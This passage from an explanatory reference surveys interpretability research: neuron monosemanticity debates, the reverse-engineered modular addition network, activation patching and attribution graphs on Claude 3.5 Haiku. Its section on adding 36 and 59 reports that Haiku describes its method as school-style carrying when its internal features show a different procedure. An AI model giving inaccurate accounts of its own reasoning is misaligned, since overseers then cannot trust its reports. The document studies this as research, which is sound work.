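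Cammarata's main argument is that several things share a neuron because neurons grow outwards from one thing to related things during training, which the essay calls recursive generalization. If superposition is the reason instead, the network groups unrelated things because they seldom interfere with each other, and the grouping tells us nothing. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to respond to unrelated texts, but the next word in many of them was "boat". The tool that flagged these texts had looked only at earlier words.

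Cammarata blames InceptionV1's design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after design improvements originally developed to help deep networks learn, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also trained versions that varied 300-fold in size. The smallest had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If networks mix unrelated things when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have done so the most. This is the best evidence in the essay, because superposition and recursive generalization predict different results.

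The 90% figure is less solid, as Cammarata largely accepts. It depends on how weak an activation must be before it is ignored, and on what counts as "one thing". People who want to find a link between two topics usually can, which is a problem for the claim that the topics each neuron responds to are linked.

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each MLP layer in this mixture-of-experts model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. On every token, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

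SAE researchers had already learned to be careful when interpreting small rises in loss. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart, a 0.4% rise was equivalent to undoing about a fifth of the training, and a 5% rise to undoing almost three quarters. A 2.9% rise would fall somewhere in between. The Qwen model may behave differently, so this is only a rough guide, but it is a reason not to treat the other 92.2% as noise.

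Tigges and colleagues also looked at which earlier neurons made a neuron fire and which later neurons used its output. They grouped these patterns into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. These modes are better evidence than a list of topics because they depend less on whether a person can see a connection between the topics. However, they say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

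Next they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. They tested each description by having a separate model use it to predict how the neuron would behave.

- It could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text.
- It guessed the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these guesses in place of an ablated neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage.
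- It could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks because random text rarely mentions the state of Colorado, so the description "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded only to Colorado's ski resorts. The 73% is harder to get with a vague description, because the guesses have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use. But it covers only the range in which neurons fire strongly, where they are easiest to describe.

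Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that networks are readable, but support also came from outside the company. Shone and Dunlap (2026) worked in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. When an MLP neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on questions about the fourth Gospel, which is John's. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description of what makes the neuron fire didn't mention John.

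Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This suggests that later layers seldom receive a mix of unrelated concepts from a single neuron. The same neuron may still help with password crackers in one case and Gospels in another, so a person who wants to know why it fired has to explain both.

### The objections

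Tigges and colleagues' ablation results come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, measuring how many neurons each model needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In models without experts, the share of neurons needed fell as the models got larger. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token still rose about 20-fold.

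| Model family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even the smallest share in Gemma 3 is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference is that their figure excludes the Qwen model's shared expert, which works on every token and which they left untouched. With it included, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit. The neurons are therefore still sparse, but less so than the 7.8% figure suggests.

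The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, the neurons there will seem to specialise in law even if they would respond to many other things. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, and says the result may not apply there.

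None of this tests Cammarata's claim about jobs, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for a token and each of them could still have one clear job. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% figure.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neuron-based explanations of AlexNet, a 2012 image network even older than InceptionV1, with explanations based on principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The neuron-based explanations were less complete and less interpretable. Cammarata could reply that old designs are the problem. That would be consistent with the InceptionV1 experiments, but it would also mean that only some networks have clean neurons, so researchers would have to check for them in each new network.

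The choice of text could matter as much as the choice of model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) asked what happens when the text is gibberish, an attempt to trick a model into breaking its rules, or a pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. People would most like an explanation in these cases. A description that works on ordinary web pages may fail on them, and an average over billions of ordinary tokens wouldn't reveal the failure.

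### Where superposition might still be

A network with clean neurons could still have superposition elsewhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects a well-trained transformer that is close to full capacity to compress features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. Compressing them everywhere would create too much interference, and would probably not be worth the error correction it required. Compression is also more necessary in the residual stream. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, 12,288 MLP neurons across four layers all write to a stream of only 768 numbers.

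Linsefors, a co-author of that study, also points out that VPD found fewer active subcomponents than the model has MLP neurons. If the neurons were in superposition, one would expect more subcomponents than neurons. This suggests that they aren't, but VPD sometimes combined two unrelated functions in one subcomponent, which would make the count too low.

If Linsefors is right, each side has been right about a different part of the network. Researchers could read MLP neurons directly but would still need another method for the vectors that carry information between layers. This would fit the history fairly well, since the evidence for tidy neurons comes from MLPs, while Bushnaq's 2024 complaint was about SAEs in the residual stream.

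### Describing neurons and understanding a network

Even if Cammarata is right and every neuron gets an accurate one-line description, what a network does also depends on how its parts combine. Both hidden neurons in the counting network already have perfect descriptions. But if the output were h₁ − h₂ instead of h₁ − 2h₂, the network would compute "or" instead of XOR, with the same hidden neurons and descriptions.

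A reader can work out how two neurons combine, but describing 286,000 neurons in ten words each would take nearly three million words for a single token. Most of those neurons are probably irrelevant to any particular question, and the circuit methods of Arora and colleagues are meant to pick out the ones that matter. Even then, the answer may involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change a lot of neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, which makes the process readable, but no single neuron contained the fact. Descriptions of MLP neurons also leave out the attention heads, which determine what information reaches each token.

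Neurons may be useful even without a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally worked better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features had similarly done worse than probes the year before. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered.

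## A small network explained almost completely: modular addition

Even accurate descriptions of every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together. For one small network, researchers have explained most of what the neurons do and how they combine. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-block transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and then worked out its procedure from its weights. This is the best-known case of reverse engineering a neural network, although later work has revised parts of the explanation.

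People do modular addition when they add hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo 113 uses the numbers 0 to 112 and starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7.

The network receives two numbers and an equals sign, and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score. As in Hinton's family trees, the inputs are only labels, so before training nothing in the vectors for 4 and 5 shows that 5 comes after 4.

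### Adding with circles

With a = 3 and b = 5, addition modulo 7 gives 1, because 3 + 5 is 8, which is one more than 7. We can also get this answer by spacing the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, about 51.4° apart, and adding their angles. If 0 is at 0°, then 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The angles add up to 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°, the position of 1.

A network can store a point on a circle as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. To add angles in this form, it needs some school trigonometry. Let w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network does the following:

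1. It turns the inputs into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines them to get the coordinates of the sum:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. It scores each candidate answer c by how close it is to the sum on the circle:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

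In our example with k = 1, step 1 gives (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (−0.22, −0.97) for 5. Step 2 gives (0.62, 0.78), which is where 1 sits on the circle. Steps 3 and 4 give these scores:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.5 |

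With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but its neighbours on the circle score almost as high. With k = 2, consecutive numbers are two places apart on the circle instead of one, so the order becomes 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. The neighbours of 1 are now 4 and 5, while 0 and 2 are further away. Every frequency gives the right answer the full score, but different wrong answers come close at each frequency, so adding frequencies increases the right answer's lead over the others.

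With 113 numbers on the circle, some wrong answers score much closer to the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35, so its total for the two frequencies is only 0.008 out of 2. An answer that is off by 16 still totals 1.955 for these two frequencies, but its score at frequency 52 is negative. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

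### The evidence for this procedure

Nanda and colleagues found the circles with the Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves and measures the size of each. The vectors for the 113 numbers could have contained 56 frequencies, and random weights would contain all of them. In the trained network, only six were more than negligible in size, and the rest of the network used five of those.

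The weights from the MLP neurons to the 113 scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the same five frequencies. The formula for cos(w(a+b)) in step 2 needs two products with equal and opposite coefficients. For frequency 14, the network nearly met this requirement, with coefficients of 44.6 and −43.6. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activations.

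Regular patterns don't prove that the network uses them, so Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed parts of the computation. Giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, which is a baseline for the losses in this table.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
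| Keep only the neuron activity that feeds the ten patterns | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the neuron activity that feeds the ten patterns | 5.27 |

This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the parts identified as important are enough for the task, and without them the network does worse than guessing. Four more networks with different random starting weights used three or four frequencies each, in different combinations, and passed the same kind of test.

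In two rows of the table, keeping only what the explanation covers improved the network. The rest seems to be noise, but it is still part of the network, so the explanation, like Towell and Shavlik's rules, is not exact. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out a larger gap. Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP produces the products in step 2, but not how neurons that can only add and apply a ReLU multiply.

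### What happened during training

Nanda and colleagues originally wanted to understand grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It had memorised these after about 1,400 passes but did badly on the other pairs until around pass 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

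Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could look for them in earlier versions of the network. They measured its error using only these frequencies (restricted loss) and its error on the training examples with these frequencies removed (excluded loss). From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, the network's results hardly changed, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, so the network was coming to rely on these frequencies. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, while it was losing what it had memorised.

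Weight decay, the steady shrinking of weights that Hinton also used, seems to drive the change. The circles need smaller weights than a memorised list of answers, and without weight decay or something similar the networks never grokked. The network changed gradually inside even though its results improved suddenly. This could matter for safety if dangerous abilities also develop gradually before they appear in a network's behaviour. But Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and they needed the finished network to know which frequencies to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as typical of such measures.

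The procedure may start to form even earlier. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies MLPs whose training data contained so many wrong answers that they never learned to add. One group of networks was only 0.40% accurate, but their weights contained rough waves, and cleaned-up networks built from the positions of those waves reached 95.8%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an existing procedure. However, the researchers supplied the clean wave shapes, and they already knew what a finished solution looks like.

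### The pizza procedure

Olah and colleagues had suggested that different networks tend to learn similar circuits. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) seemed to provide a counterexample. It called the procedure above the "clock" and described another, the "pizza", in very similar networks that added numbers modulo 59.

The pizza procedure also places the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint between the two inputs. Modulo 7, 3 and 5 add up to 1, and their midpoint is inside the circle in the direction of 205.7°. The numbers 0 and 1 also add up to 1, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 25.7°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer gets two opposite slices of the circle, like those of a pizza.

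To find the answer, the network has to double the angle. Doubling either 205.7° or 25.7° leads to 51.4°, the position of 1. Zhong and colleagues showed that absolute values are enough to do this approximately:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides never differ by more than about 0.17. A network with ReLUs can easily compute absolute values. For example, the subtracting XOR network from the start of this reference computes |x₁ − x₂| with two neurons. The clock procedure has to multiply its inputs, which is harder.

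The score for a candidate c is now

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which is zero when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums. This is a second reason for the pizza procedure to use several frequencies, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the answers right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

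They compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they fixed so that it always gave both inputs the same weight. Both solved the task perfectly. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the right answer depended on how far apart the inputs were, as the pizza formula predicts. On a single circle, this formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The ordinary transformer's scores didn't depend on the distance between the inputs in this way.

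Many networks seemed to use neither procedure. By a fairly strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had arranged the numbers in circles. Others had arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those for later study.

### Are they really different?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and pizza networks do nearly the same thing. They looked at the values entering the MLP neurons. These should form a circle if attention had added the angles, with all pairs that share a sum at the same point, and fill a disc if it had only averaged the inputs. They found a disc in both kinds of network, including models that Zhong and colleagues had published, and a similar pattern across hundreds of newly trained networks. They concluded that the pure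 clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

I would not go quite as far as calling the two identical, since their own appendix shows differences.

Some neurons in the ordinary transformers receive a true product of the two inputs. The two kinds of network still differ strongly on one of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which compares how the scores respond to small changes in each input.

Much of the 2023 explanation still holds. The network still uses circles, several frequencies and the final scoring, and the ablations still show that it depends on them. The change is to the account of step 2, in which attention was supposed to do much of the multiplying.

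McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give a single description that covers clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs. In all of them, most first-layer neurons receive a wave in a plus a wave in b, so the ReLU does most of the combining. Each frequency then narrows down the answer. In the table for addition modulo 7, k = 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and k = 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5, so only 1 gets a positive score from both.

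This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime such as 113 can't be split up like this, so the networks use groups of numbers that are merely close together on a circle. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of frequencies needed should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks closely matched this prediction. But the description fits so many networks partly because it leaves out how each one does the arithmetic.

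For MLPs with one hidden layer, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fills in much of that detail. Each neuron responds to one frequency, and its output mixes the correct signal with errors that depend on where its wave starts. The waves of neurons with the same frequency start at evenly spread positions, so most of the errors cancel. The paper proves that in an idealised version two false peaks remain, at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the peak at the right answer. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the false peaks are at 6 and 3.

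They also swapped the ReLU in a trained network for other functions. With the absolute value or the square, the network still got every answer right. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing among the 23 possible answers. This makes sense because ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x parts cancel across the neurons. The result also largely explains how such neurons multiply, since (x + y)² contains the product 2xy.

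Another result explains why networks end up with different frequencies. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and the frequency that starts out largest and best aligned between the input and output weights grows fastest. But training doesn't have to find waves just because they can solve the task, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work has not fully explained why it finds them at all.

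### Why this network could be explained

The network is tiny, and its task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check an explanation on all of them. They also know the right answer for each input and can tell whether the network has learned a rule or memorised the answers.

Existing mathematics helped at least as much. The Fourier transform is a standard tool for anything that repeats, and without it the weights would have looked like noise. The tool also has to suit the problem. An earlier study of transformers that had learned modular multiplication found a mixture of all frequencies and no clear structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) gives a clock-like explanation by first relabelling the numbers so that multiplication becomes addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Someone who didn't know to relabel the numbers might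 have concluded that the network had no readable procedure.

Other networks learn similar solutions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds waves and the same trigonometry in a network that produces its answers as images. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory to a family of operations that work like modular addition. But mathematicians understood these tasks long before anyone trained a network on them.

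Even with these advantages, Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work, and they thought larger models would require automated methods. A language model can also add, but it uses a small part of a much larger network to do so, and researchers first have to find that part.

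## Tracing how a language model reaches an answer

To find the part of a language model that produces an answer, researchers change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes. They can ablate a component or use activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from a run on a different prompt. The component then carries information about the other prompt, and researchers can trace the effects of that information.

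### Copying an activation between two prompts

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Two of their prompts make a good pair for patching:

- Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is
- Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is

The right answers are Austin and Sacramento. Patching takes three steps.

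1. Run the model on the Oakland prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Dallas prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved one. This could be the residual stream at the word "is", halfway through the layers. The later layers then carry on from the altered activation.
3. Measure how far the answer has moved. A common measure is the logit difference, here the score for "Austin" minus the score for "Sacramento", before the model turns its scores into probabilities.

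If the difference is 6 on the Dallas prompt, −6 on the Oakland prompt and −4 after the copy, this one activation has moved the difference 10 of the 12 points towards Sacramento.

We can conclude that the activation contains information that distinguishes the two prompts, and that later layers use it. That information might represent California, but it might also still represent Oakland or already represent Sacramento. If we copy the activation into a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state and the model answers "Los Angeles", the activation contained more than the answer "Sacramento".

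The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find. Both of these prompts are requests for a capital, so copying the output of a component that only detects such requests does not change the answer.

Even a component that differs between the prompts can seem unimportant. The counting network from the start of this reference outputs 0 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for (0, 1). Copying h₁ from the second run into the first leaves the output at 0, because h₂ still suppresses it. Copying h₁ from the first run into the second raises the output from 1 to 2. Someone who tried only the first copy would wrongly conclude that h₁ doesn't matter.

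Patching is also slow. Each test needs another run of the model, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing*, and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons to test at every token. A faster version called attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch, but *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) warns that such approximations introduce errors. Researchers who find all the important components still have to work out what each one represents.

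### A readable substitute for the MLPs

Ameisen and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, wanted to find the parts, their meanings and their connections together. Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to one output token.

The MLP layers are the first obstacle. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a feature found by a sparse autoencoder is usually spread over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to trace how one feature affects another through an MLP. They used transcoders instead. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input, so a transcoder can replace the MLP.

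Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. For the third layer, the formulas are:

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream, a₃ lists the activations of the features that read from this layer, and ŷ₃ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero. The tables E and D contain the transcoder's weights. Training adjusts these weights to bring ŷ₃ close to the real MLP output while keeping few features active.

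The cross-layer design makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read but could be misleading. The ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph leaves out part of how the model works.

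Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP with the transcoder's predictions and called the result the replacement model. They tested one built from an 18-layer research model, using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to avoid trivial cases. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. That result is for the 18-layer model, not Haiku, whose largest transcoder had 30 million features but almost twice the reconstruction error (21.7% compared with 11.5%).

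### Making the substitute match on one prompt

A substitute that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to why the original gave its answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the transcoder's errors at every layer and token. This correction guarantees that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

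The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. They affect later features, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from. In one example, a request to write malware was disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. Transcoders are likely to do badly on a prompt like this because it is so unlike ordinary text.

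The method also freezes attention. The graph includes the information that attention heads move between tokens, but takes as given which tokens they draw on. For example, given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer. It doesn't show why attention went to that word, though the reason is presumably that "Aunt" came just before it. A graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War similarly traced the answer "B" to the option marked B, without explaining how Haiku identified 1945 as correct.

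In July 2025, Anthropic published an extension that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these explanations to the graphs. The two main papers from March do not include this extension, and Ameisen and colleagues wrote that frozen attention made many of their graphs "essentially useless".

### Drawing the graph

Freezing makes the arithmetic simple. With attention fixed, the transcoder in place of the MLPs and the model's rescaling steps also fixed, only multiplication and addition remain between one feature and the next. The direct effect of feature s on feature t is

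effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the effects coming into a feature add up to its total input. To take some invented numbers, suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" gets input from three nodes. A Texas feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. A feature for naming capitals has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, so it contributes 1.2. An error node contributes −0.2. The total is 3, and the Texas feature accounts for two thirds of it.

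Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output through all paths, direct and indirect. They then keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of this influence and prune the rest. For one prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes, while a more generous threshold left 236. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

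People then group the remaining features by hand. For a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as one. They tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

People can make mistakes when they label and group features. Ameisen and colleagues misread some features even in arithmetic, where they could later check each feature against every two-digit sum. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), language models label and group the features instead. The groups are useful, but the grouping doesn't yet account for a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its connections to other features, so two features with similar descriptions might end up together even if they do different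 jobs.

A finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues suppress a group of features in that model and check whether other features and the output change as predicted. If the graph contains a chain from A to B to C, the informative results of suppressing A are the drop in C and the change in the output, because the drop in B follows almost automatically from how the test works.

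Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed the answer too little. This suggests that their groups of features capture only part of what the model uses.

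### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku could answer the Dallas question by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin in sentences like this one.

Lindsey and colleagues found both an indirect route from Dallas to Austin, through Texas, and a direct one. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then both promote "Austin".

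The tests support the two-step route. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the capital-naming features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming features made Haiku give answers that weren't capitals. Lindsey and colleagues had labelled and grouped the features before running these tests, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

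They also suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt. Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. This resembles activation patching but exchanges a named group of features instead of a whole vector. It answers the question that the simpler experiment left open, because the copied features respond to California and come before the ones that promote "Sacramento". If Haiku had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, the exchange should not have worked.

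### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the answer, and another works out its last digit. Lindsey and colleagues describe the main features on the way to 95 roughly like this:

| Path | Features for one of the numbers | Features for the pair | Features for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Near 57 | Near 36 plus near 60 | Near 92 |
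| Last digit | Ends in 9 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | Ends in 5 |

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The features for pairs work like entries in an addition table that Haiku has memorised.

Haiku needs these entries for the same reason that a single neuron can't compute XOR. Suppose a feature should be active only when two numbers add up to 5, and its input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, even though neither equals 5. An intermediate step can solve this problem, as the hidden neurons do for XOR.

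When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. The experiment shows that the paths are largely separate, but the graph doesn't reliably predict the exact wrong answer. Adding the remaining 9 to itself would explain why 98 ends in 8, but when they suppressed the features for 9 instead, adding 6 to itself would have given 92, and Haiku answered 91.

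Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The graph for its answer in this conversation contained the same features as before and did not show this procedure. Haiku does combine the 6 and the 9, but the rest of the reply describes the method that schools teach. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. One example isn't enough to estimate how often a model's account of itself is wrong, but it shows that a model can give a correct answer and a sensible explanation that doesn't describe how it reached that answer.

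The procedure partly resembles the clock from the previous section, since a last digit is a number modulo 10 and the model combines several partial answers to narrow down the result. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers with patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, which is consistent with a clock. Ameisen and colleagues discuss this work and think their own features show much the same method in another form. However, some features don't fit, such as one for numbers that start with 9.

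### What one graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is a rough personal estimate. The cases in their paper come from that quarter, and even there, they say, the explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model did. They warn that a safety audit that found nothing wrong would be weak evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

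When the method works, it can find things researchers didn't think to look for, because a graph starts from everything that is active rather than from a guess about what to change, as patching does. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began, though the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Haiku end the line with "habit". But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

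A graph also covers only one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, so someone who compared the graphs would underestimate how much the three computations share. Someone could also overestimate the overlap between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, although several features looked as if they simply promoted that word.

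The weights between features stay the same for every input, so studying them is one way to get beyond single prompts. But many of the largest weights connect features that never seem to be active together, and these weights may have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues got a readable picture for addition by considering only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

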